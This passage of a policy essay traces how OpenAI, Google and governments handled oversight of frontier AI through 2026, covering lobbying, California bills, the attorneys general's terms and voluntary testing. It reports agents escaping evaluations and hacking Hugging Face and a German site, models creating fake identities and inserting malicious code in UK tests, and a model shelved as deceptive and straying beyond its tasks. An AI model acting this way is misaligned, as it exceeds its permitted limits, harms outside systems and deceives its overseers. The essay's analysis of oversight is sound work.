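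The patchwork argument is weaker for large developers than for start-ups. Following even three different laws could be a serious burden for a start-up with ten employees, but a few extra audits add little to the costs of a company that spends more than $100 million on training one model. Large developers have a better complaint when laws conflict, for instance if one state requires a company to publish test results that another requires it to keep secret. They can also fairly object that a single large state may end up setting rules for the whole country, since developers don't want to build a separate model for California.

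A federal law at least as strict as the state laws it replaced would solve these problems. Preemption without such a law would also solve them, but only by removing the rules. OpenAI's 2025 submissions were closer to preemption without such a law than its later proposals were.

### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025, OpenAI's lawyers also subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised the company, as part of its court fight with Elon Musk over its plans to restructure. One was Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53.

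Kwon publicly defended the subpoenas, saying that Encode had backed Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. That could explain questions about Musk's money, but it's much harder to see why the lawsuit required messages about a state safety bill. A subpoena from a very rich company may also intimidate a small organisation, even if the organisation never hands over a document.

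### Greg Brockman's political fund

Leading the Future is a super PAC that campaigns against state rules on AI. Its backers, who include OpenAI president Brockman and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, launched it in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

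The fund chose as its first target Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI safety. The fund has also pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

The fund's link to OpenAI is Brockman, the company's president, who co-wrote its 2023 post on superintelligence. But the money is his own, and OpenAI has taken a different position from the fund on some of the same laws. By September 2026, OpenAI was listing the RAISE Act among the laws it supported, while Brockman was financing the fund, which had campaigned against the politician who wrote the act.

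The Next Web suggested that the two positions are consistent if the concern is which rules states pass, not whether they pass any. That may be true of OpenAI, but it fits the fund less well, since Bores's law was one of those that OpenAI wanted Congress to build on. The simplest explanation is that Brockman and OpenAI's policy team do not entirely agree, or did not when the fund chose its targets. Legislators are still likely to notice who is paying, and may not care much whether it is the company or its president.

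### OpenAI asks for compulsory rules

OpenAI's position began to change publicly with its June 2026 blueprint, which asked for mandatory testing without a veto. Its argument about the states changed more slowly. In its newsletter *Keeping America out in front on AI* that summer, the company still warned that a patchwork of state laws would cause confusion about "which models can be deployed, when, and to whom". But while it had once wanted states to leave frontier models alone, it now wanted them to adopt similar safety laws if Congress was too slow.

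Lehane (2026), the executive who had written the 2025 submissions, made the clearest statement on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and wanted Congress to pass it before adjourning in December. The rules would apply only to the few laboratories that build the most capable systems, and would include common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and reports of serious incidents.

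Lehane explained the change by saying that AI was already speeding up the research behind the next generation of models, and that this called for more than voluntary commitments. He also said OpenAI had reconsidered some state bills after a recent jump in what models could do.

Another, less comfortable reason to act was that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had got into outside computer systems during tests. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a message board for other agents. OpenAI's officials had known for weeks without making it public.

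Under one of Lehane's proposals, if a model got past another organisation's security without permission during development or testing, and read, changed or destroyed protected material, the developer would have to tell the victim promptly in writing. This rule would probably have obliged OpenAI to contact the German site's owner, if the agents had broken through the site's security. OpenAI was asking for a legal duty that would have embarrassed it a few months earlier, which makes the request more credible.

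The Next Web was more sceptical. It pointed out that a large laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would cost OpenAI little, while a smaller company might need a new department to comply. The exemption for developers far from the frontier addresses much of this concern, but it doesn't help a new company that is catching up. A law requiring what OpenAI already does would still have an effect, because OpenAI could no longer stop when money was short or a competitor was ahead.

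The Next Web also reported that OpenAI demanded compulsory alignment tests before deployment. But Lehane mentioned such a test only as one OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before using it more widely inside the company. He wanted governments to agree on safety standards for "when and how development should slow or stop", but did not propose giving any agency the power to stop a company.

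### The four California bills

On the same day, OpenAI endorsed four California bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Whom it mainly binds |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a way to designate independent organisations that assess AI risks | Assessors |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence and transparency | Auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
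| AB 1864 | Require companies that make synthetic DNA, or the machines that produce it, to follow federal screening standards | DNA synthesis companies |

Only SB 1119 would put much of a burden on OpenAI itself. SB 813 and AB 1405 could matter more in the long run, because the value of a required audit depends on the auditor. None of the four bills would let California stop the release of a frontier model.

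The endorsements also came after the legislature had passed all four bills, so OpenAI could influence only the governor's decision. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 within about a day of the announcement. Lehane would still have preferred federal rules for independent assessments, since assessors need access to very sensitive information, but he thought California could help set the standards while Congress did nothing.

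OpenAI did not endorse every measure states were considering. That week, Florida's attorney general proposed criminal penalties for AI companies and a power to suspend them from operating in the state, which would be a severe form of veto. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had said nothing about the proposal.

By September 2026, OpenAI supported much of what SB 1047 would have required two years earlier, including published safety plans, yearly audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It had still not asked for a law against releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

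Lehane's explanation, that models have become much more capable, is a good reason to want stricter rules in 2026 but a weaker defence of OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have exempted the models of that year and started to apply as developers built larger ones, so it was designed for the situation OpenAI now describes. OpenAI's objection to state regulation could still justify its opposition, but the company has since decided that state laws are better than waiting.

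Altman's tone had changed too. In early September, he confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra before its release and stressed that this was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." He expected close work with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere to become more important, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). In May 2025, he had been unsure whether the government needed to set standards at all.

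### Google's lobbying and Hassabis's proposals

Google sent a letter opposing SB 1047 and argued in Brussels that the strictest duties should fall on the users of general-purpose AI. In March 2025, it told the White House that it wanted one national framework for frontier models in place of differing state laws. These positions were the company's, though they are easy to confuse with the proposals of Hassabis, who ran its AI laboratory until August 2026.

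Hassabis mostly talked about international bodies in those years and did not propose a US one until July 2026. Someone with those views can oppose a Californian law without being inconsistent. But Google's arguments in Europe conflict with his latest plan, which would test general-purpose models before anyone has chosen a use for them and would eventually bar those that fail from the American market.

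Google's June 2026 policy paper accepted testing by governments, which made it closer to Hassabis's plan than Google's earlier lobbying had been. The paper also asked countries to recognise each other's test results, extending the argument against a patchwork of state rules to rules that differ between countries. In September, Google was exploring an industry standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic.

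The table shows what each measure would have let outsiders do, and where the companies stood.

| Episode | Level of outside power at stake | Company position |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk" label in the EU's AI Act, 2022–2023 | Disclosure and official assessment | OpenAI and Google against it for general-purpose models |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Inspection by auditors, and a ban on unreasonably risky releases that the state could enforce in court | OpenAI and Google against |
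| Government approval before release, May 2025 | Veto | Altman against |
| Federal AI standards, May 2025 | Advice | Altman thought them helpful but unnecessary |
| Preemption for CAISI's partners, October 2025 | Voluntary testing in place of binding state rules | OpenAI in favour |
| Testing by each developer's own government, June 2026 | Inspection | Google in favour, if other countries accept the results |
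| Four California bills, September 2026 | Mostly standards for outside inspectors, with binding rules for children's chatbots | OpenAI in favour |
| Compulsory national rules, September 2026 | Disclosure and inspection, without a veto | OpenAI in favour |

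## What power have the companies given to outsiders?

A company can give up control of its models without waiting for a law. It can change who owns it, sign binding terms with a government, or let outsiders test a model before customers get it. DeepMind spent years asking Google for an independent structure and did not get one. OpenAI accepted binding terms in 2025, largely because two state attorneys general could insist on them. Neither company appears to have given an outside body a lasting right to stop it from training or releasing a model.

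### DeepMind's bid for independence

Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, and as part of the sale Google agreed to an ethics board for DeepMind's technology. DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on the board, so outsiders could not judge whether its members were independent. Google now owned DeepMind, and only those two companies could have enforced the agreement on the board or the promise about military use that Google later dropped.

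DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence. Google ended the talks in late April 2021, and Parmy Olson reported this in the Wall Street Journal in May. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article about Olson's report, described long-running tensions over money. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and badly wanted to make money from its research.

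*What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that the managers had proposed several options, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. These two options would have transferred different amounts of power.

A partial spin-out would have made DeepMind a separate company in which Google kept some of the shares. With 60% of the votes, Google could still have chosen the directors and, through them, made all five decisions about DeepMind's models. With 40%, it would have lost that control if the other shareholders voted together. But new investors would also have wanted a return, so DeepMind might have faced much the same pressure to sell products.

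A non-profit has no shareholders, and its directors have to pursue a stated purpose. Under this plan, Google could have lost DeepMind's profits and the power to decide on training and release. That power would have gone to DeepMind's new board, which might have consisted of independent experts or of Hassabis and his colleagues.

Independence from Google would not by itself have put DeepMind under public oversight. A self-governing DeepMind could have refused military work or held back a product that Google wanted to sell, but outsiders could not have forced it to do either unless its charter gave them a role.

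DeepMind got an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, Singh reported. Such a board can catch mistakes, but it gives outsiders no power because Google is reviewing its own work. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. When Hassabis talked to the Guardian that October about an equivalent of CERN for AI safety, his laboratory was more closely tied to Google than it had been a year earlier.

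### What two attorneys general got from OpenAI

No outside party had a legal right to object to what DeepMind's owner did. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had that right over OpenAI, because it began as a charity. OpenAI has been a Delaware non-profit since 2015, with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the people a non-profit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everybody. California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state.

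OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked on it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they intervened, OpenAI proposed to keep the non-profit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. A year after the review began, both attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan in return for a set of commitments.

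The commitments create a way to stop a dangerous model:

1. The company finishes a model and finds that its own risk thresholds allow a release.
2. The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit's board, can demand more safeguards or halt the release anyway.
3. If the matter reaches the company's directors, they may consider only the mission. The law normally lets directors think about shareholders' profits, but these directors may not do so on questions of safety and security.
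4. If the directors defy the committee, the non-profit's board can remove them and appoint others.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025) also requires the company and the non-profit to agree on an "effective approval right" for the committee over safety matters, and to give Bonta's office a copy of the agreement. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend all of the company's board meetings but may not join the board. The committee has four members, and Kolter has said that its work ranges from existential risks to the ordinary problems of widely used chatbots, according to Fortune (2025).

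The company also needs the non-profit's approval to change its mission, sell most of the business or issue new shares that carry a vote on directors. The non-profit can use the company's models, research and staff for free.

So a veto over release does exist. But the people who hold it are directors of OpenAI's own non-profit, and neither attorney general can use it or order the committee to use it. The attorneys general mainly got information. California's terms are the more detailed:

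- Senior company managers have to be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a non-profit board committee twice a year.
- The company has to publish a report on its mission at least once a year.
- The non-profit has to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
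- Bonta can hire experts to examine such a change and send the non-profit the bill.

If the non-profit's board decides to let a larger company take over OpenAI, Bonta's office gets a letter and has 21 days to study the deal with experts whom OpenAI pays for. The office can ask a court to step in if it thinks the deal betrays the charity. The 21-day rule wouldn't apply if OpenAI finished a model that could shut down a power grid, and the subject might not come up until the next quarterly meeting.

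Bonta got some terms that have little to do with AI safety. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside protecting charitable assets and prioritizing safety.

The memorandum is hard to escape, since neither side can end it alone and a San Francisco court settles disputes. But the non-profit's control depends on a special class of shares, which the memorandum leaves the non-profit's board free to give up. Bonta would probably hear about such a move in advance, but he would have to persuade a judge to block it.

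The larger weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment of the deal's first year by its critics, found that nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If all 11 vote and a simple majority decides, removing a company director takes six votes. Even if both of the other directors are in favour, at least four votes must come from people who sit on the company's board.

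### Have the new powers been used?

OpenAI has carried out at least some of the terms. It had a year to find a second director who would sit only on the non-profit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* complained that this was only about six weeks before the deadline and looked like a response to bad publicity. The appointment still added a director with a background in AI safety research and no seat on the company's board.

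The important powers are harder to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the non-profit's control "illusory" when the deal was announced, because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. There still appears to be no public case of the committee halting a release against the company's wishes. The committee's power to say no may have influenced decisions in private without ever being used openly, but the public cannot tell whether this has happened.

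The best test of the committee so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. The committee oversees OpenAI's development of models as well as their release, so its job included the safety of internal evaluations. In November 2025, critics had questioned whether a handful of part-time directors could do that job. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which worked on severe risks, shortly before the attack.

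The attorneys general used their general legal powers to respond to the attack. In early August, fifteen of them, led by Iowa's, wrote to Altman, describing how an agent had reached the internet through a software flaw (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026). They asked OpenAI to pause only the internal tests that push models to attempt advanced attacks, until the company showed that it could run them responsibly (The Next Web, *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*). Jennings, who had approved the restructuring a year earlier, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

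Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment they could break out of, missed signs of earlier escapes, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), the suit also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

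Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. He also named the non-profit as a defendant, although the 2025 terms rely on it to keep the company safe.

The meetings Bonta had negotiated evidently did not tell him enough. He had to send subpoenas, and he alleges that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI had not replied to a request for comment when *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) was published. If Bonta's account is accurate, even the right to information, the weakest power the state obtained, has not worked well when the state needed it. If he wins an injunction, a court could impose conditions on OpenAI's internal tests, and the state would then have more say over them than it negotiated in 2025.

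### What government testers can do

OpenAI and Google say governments should test frontier models, and some of this testing already happens by agreement. In August 2024, the US institute now called CAISI signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work.

A government tester with early access to a model can learn things that the company's customers cannot. For example, it can try to get the model to help with a cyberattack and tell the developer which safeguards failed in time to fix them. The developer decides what to do about the findings. This arrangement counts as inspection on the scale of outside power, but it lasts only as long as the company agrees to it.

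Testing can still produce results that are uncomfortable for the companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the actions were by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two were by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Once such findings are public, legislators and customers don't have to rely only on the developer's own account. The findings also show that an inspectorate would need its own secure test environments, since a model can misbehave in a government's test as easily as in a company's.

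Companies also decide when to disclose information. In April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had published its report on the safety risks of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that an expert on AI governance called the report "meager" and "worrisome". A late report can still help researchers and future customers, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to object before the release. If it reveals a serious problem, people have already been using the model for weeks. A law requiring publication before release would have forced Google to finish the report in time or delay the launch.

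The closest thing to an outside veto came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to a group of partners approved by the US government, as SiliconANGLE reported on 2 July. This gave officials a say in who could use the models during that first stage, which is part of the decision about release. OpenAI agreed shortly after a government order had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so the agreement may not have been entirely voluntary.

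This was stronger than anything in OpenAI's June blueprint, under which CAISI could only make recommendations. But approving customers could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it began in OpenAI's own tests. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, according to Fortune (2026).

### When OpenAI stopped itself

OpenAI has held back its models several times since that attack, sometimes going further than any outsider could have required.

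The first concerned OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on severe risks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

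On 1 September, the company concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never given a model this rating before. Fortune reported that OpenAI had also deactivated the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack and was isolating its test environments more thoroughly.

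Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, that paying customers would follow "in the coming days", and that OpenAI kept the most powerful hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

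Less than four weeks had passed since the August warning. That may have been long enough, if the new safeguards were good. But OpenAI had written the framework, run the tests, set the rating and judged the safeguards itself, so outsiders had to take its word that they were adequate.

Constantin reported that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the company has since said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI paused alone, so it took the risk of falling behind competitors, which it wants shared rules to remove.

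Later that month, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can lead it to act against its commercial interests, because it gave up a nearly finished flagship product. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

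ABC News noted that both Altman's and Amodei's companies had released new models by the time the two men addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, about a week after their first calls to "pace the frontier". The releases do not necessarily contradict those calls, since a company can want the whole field to slow down and still sell a model it believes is safe, particularly if its rivals are selling theirs. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but Anthropic itself would decide how much was necessary.

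### Why a pause does not hand over a decision

The table places each arrangement on the scale from advice to ownership.

| Arrangement | Who holds the power | Level of outside power |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, agreed in 2014 | A board whose members DeepMind declined to name | Not public |
| Independent structure for DeepMind | A new board, if Google had agreed | None, because the talks failed |
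| DeepMind's ethics board, 2021 | Mostly Google executives | None |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of OpenAI's own non-profit | None, although the committee has a veto over release |
| Attorneys general's terms for OpenAI | California and Delaware | Disclosure, which California can enforce in court |
| Pre-release testing | CAISI and the UK institute | Inspection, for as long as the company agrees |
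| First release of GPT-5.6 | US government | Partial veto, over the first customers |
| OpenAI's pause and shelved model | OpenAI | None |

A pause can be costly, sincere and good for safety without giving anyone outside the company any power. If OpenAI's next model failed the alignment tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a week before a competitor launched a better product, the people deciding whether the failure mattered would be the ones who would lose customers by waiting. They could shelve this model too, or they could decide that the test was too strict. If an outside body had to approve the release, OpenAI would need to convince someone who had nothing to gain from it.

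OpenAI's pause also did not bind Google or Anthropic, which were free to use the time to catch up. An outside body with authority over all three companies could require them to pause at the same time and could set the conditions for ending the pause in advance.

Self-restraint is quick, though, and it reached OpenAI's training and internal tests, where the outside powers in the table are weak or missing. The attack on Hugging Face and the escape in September both began inside the company. The power to block a release, which Hassabis's Standards Body could eventually have, would not have prevented either incident. To prevent incidents like these, an outside body would need some authority over what a company does with a model before releasing it.

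## How have governments responded?

Only a government can require every AI company to accept inspection. The US government matters most because most of the leading developers are American. In 2026 it asked them to share models voluntarily, considered an industry-funded regulator without creating one, and rejected an international one. It also intervened twice to control who could use particular models, without any settled procedure for doing so.

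### A voluntary review in Washington

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access to advanced models before their release. The order he signed on 2 June asks for only a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

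The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process that runs roughly like this:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
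3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the operators of important systems can use the model to strengthen their defences.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use it to set up the licensing agency that Altman recommended to the Senate in 2023, although Congress could still create one.

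The threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping to design a biological virus would not count as a covered frontier model. The plan Hassabis published six weeks later would also test for biological weapons skills and deception, and would eventually make the tests compulsory. An official has since said that the administration finalised its voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

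### The summer's improvised controls

The administration intervened more when particular models worried it. In June, it used export controls to block foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies said the government's actions were out of proportion to the safety problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

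An export control can give a government a powerful veto over a company with customers around the world. But it restricts who may use a model and sets no standard for how safe the model has to be, so Anthropic could not have checked beforehand that its models met one. The control might not have affected a developer that sold only to Americans.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* called the two episodes "improvised regulation". It reported that officials publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" but privately admitted that they could not leave the industry entirely alone.

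### What happened to the standards body

The companies' complaints helped produce a plan for more predictable oversight. In July, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Kahn explained that the SEC was a natural choice because US law explicitly lets it delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. The plan was similar to the one Hassabis had published that week.

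It was also meant to satisfy Wall Street, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. Both industries would have had a larger role in setting the standards. Banks might have made the tests stricter, since a model good at breaking into their systems would hurt them, but they have less reason to care whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

According to Claims Journal, it was unclear what tests the proposed regulator would run, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded at the time. Trump had not yet reviewed the proposal. The release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 pushed officials to work faster, but it also gave opponents an argument. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on technology, said America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models.

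A draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organisation circulated inside the Trump administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In early December 2026, there was still no public sign of the organisation.

A much smaller version of the idea has reached the SEC. The Long-Term Stock Exchange has filed proposed AI safety standards that would require an annual independent examination and public reports on companies' AI risks and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Stock exchanges are also self-regulatory organisations, so the SEC already has a procedure for approving their rules. But a company that dislikes one exchange's rules can list its shares on another.

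### An accord instead of a regulator

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. According to ABC News, he said the country was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. A week later, he signed a two-page accord with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Brockman signed for OpenAI and Sundar Pichai for Google.

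Despite its name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is about today's frontier models. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

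Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A new AI self-policing pact raised questions about enforcement even before the White House released it, according to Gold and Talcott (2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*).

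A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force now follows up on the accord. It is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. In December, it agreed on dates with the companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

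| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check that the company is keeping its promises |

The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company that hired an auditor on 30 December and received the first report three years later would have kept its promise. If the auditor found that the company's monitoring did not work, the report would go to the company's own board under the accord, and the company could keep selling the model.

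OpenAI had asked for more than this. In its June blueprint, it called on Congress to require yearly audits, government tests before release, and publication of the results.

### Trouble at the government's testing centre

That blueprint also depended on CAISI, which had a difficult year. The administration replaced its first choice to run the centre, Colin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reported that some people believed CAISI had lost influence in a struggle over which agencies should lead on AI.

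By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this raised concerns about the centre's independence.

Those concerns matter even if every test is voluntary. Suppose the centre finds the same flaw in models from two companies, one of which is in a dispute with the president. If the White House can influence how the results are handled, it might publicise that company's flaw and ignore the other's. Companies would then have a reason to stop sharing their models, and customers would have less reason to trust a good result.

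### The United States and China

In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Beijing mistook it for a deliberate attack. The channel doesn't give either country a right to inspect the other's laboratories.

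The results of the November talks between Trump and Xi Jinping are less clear. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. These accounts include nothing like an IAEA safeguards agreement.

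China is also promoting its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In a speech in Shanghai in July, Xi argued for developing AI through global collaboration and offered Chinese technology and training to developing countries. He also presented China as a champion of open-source AI, Kahn reported. Open-source AI would give many countries access to the technology, but it is hard to reconcile with an inspectorate that can restrict dangerous models.

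### The G7 and the case for enforceable terms

Altman and Hassabis had lunch with Trump and the other G7 leaders in Evian, France, on 17 June, according to a Council on Foreign Relations photo caption. At the summit, the leaders and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed common standards for advanced models. Altman's proposal for a US-led forum, which he published two weeks later, grew out of those talks.

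Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution responded that the G7 should accept the companies' help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable, SiliconANGLE reported. They had good reason to insist on this at the start, because governments have the most influence while the companies still want something from them, such as one set of standards instead of seven. Once companies have a voluntary agreement that satisfies the public, they have less reason to accept a stricter one.

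But the G7 has no inspectors or courts, so its members would have to enforce an agreement through their own laws. Two weeks before the summit, the American order had disclaimed any authority to require licenses.

The other six could try to act without the United States. If they allowed only tested models on their markets, OpenAI and Google would have to cooperate or lose some of their richest customers. But the United States could retaliate. Its June order had just shown that it could cut foreigners off from an American model at short notice, and that might hurt a European hospital that relied on the model sooner than the company that made it. The six would also have no right to inspect training in Texas or California.

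### Disagreement at the Security Council

France convened the UN Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband accepted the executives' warnings, saying "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a single set of global standards.

The American representative, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He wanted allies to share in the technology's benefits instead. China called for shared global governance (The News International, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*).

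China's stated position is closer to what the executives asked for, but China risks little by supporting a global body while the United States opposes one. Accepting foreign inspectors in its own data centres would be better evidence of its support, but China has not had to decide whether to do so because of the American opposition.

The executives disagreed with the United States more than with most other speakers. Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, work out how to verify what models can do, and set common standards for testing. Yoshua Bengio went further and called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

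The UN Security Council could in theory give an AI inspectorate more power than the IAEA has, because the Council's decisions can bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto any such decision.

### What the UN has created

The General Assembly has no such veto, and in August 2025 it set up two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Bengio co-chairs the panel, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Shang and Tan, 2026). The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the panel's findings and compare their policies.

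Both UN bodies can only advise. The panel's yearly report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe a danger but can't tell governments what to do about it. The panel also has no right to access companies' models or records. The General Assembly excluded military AI from both bodies' remit.

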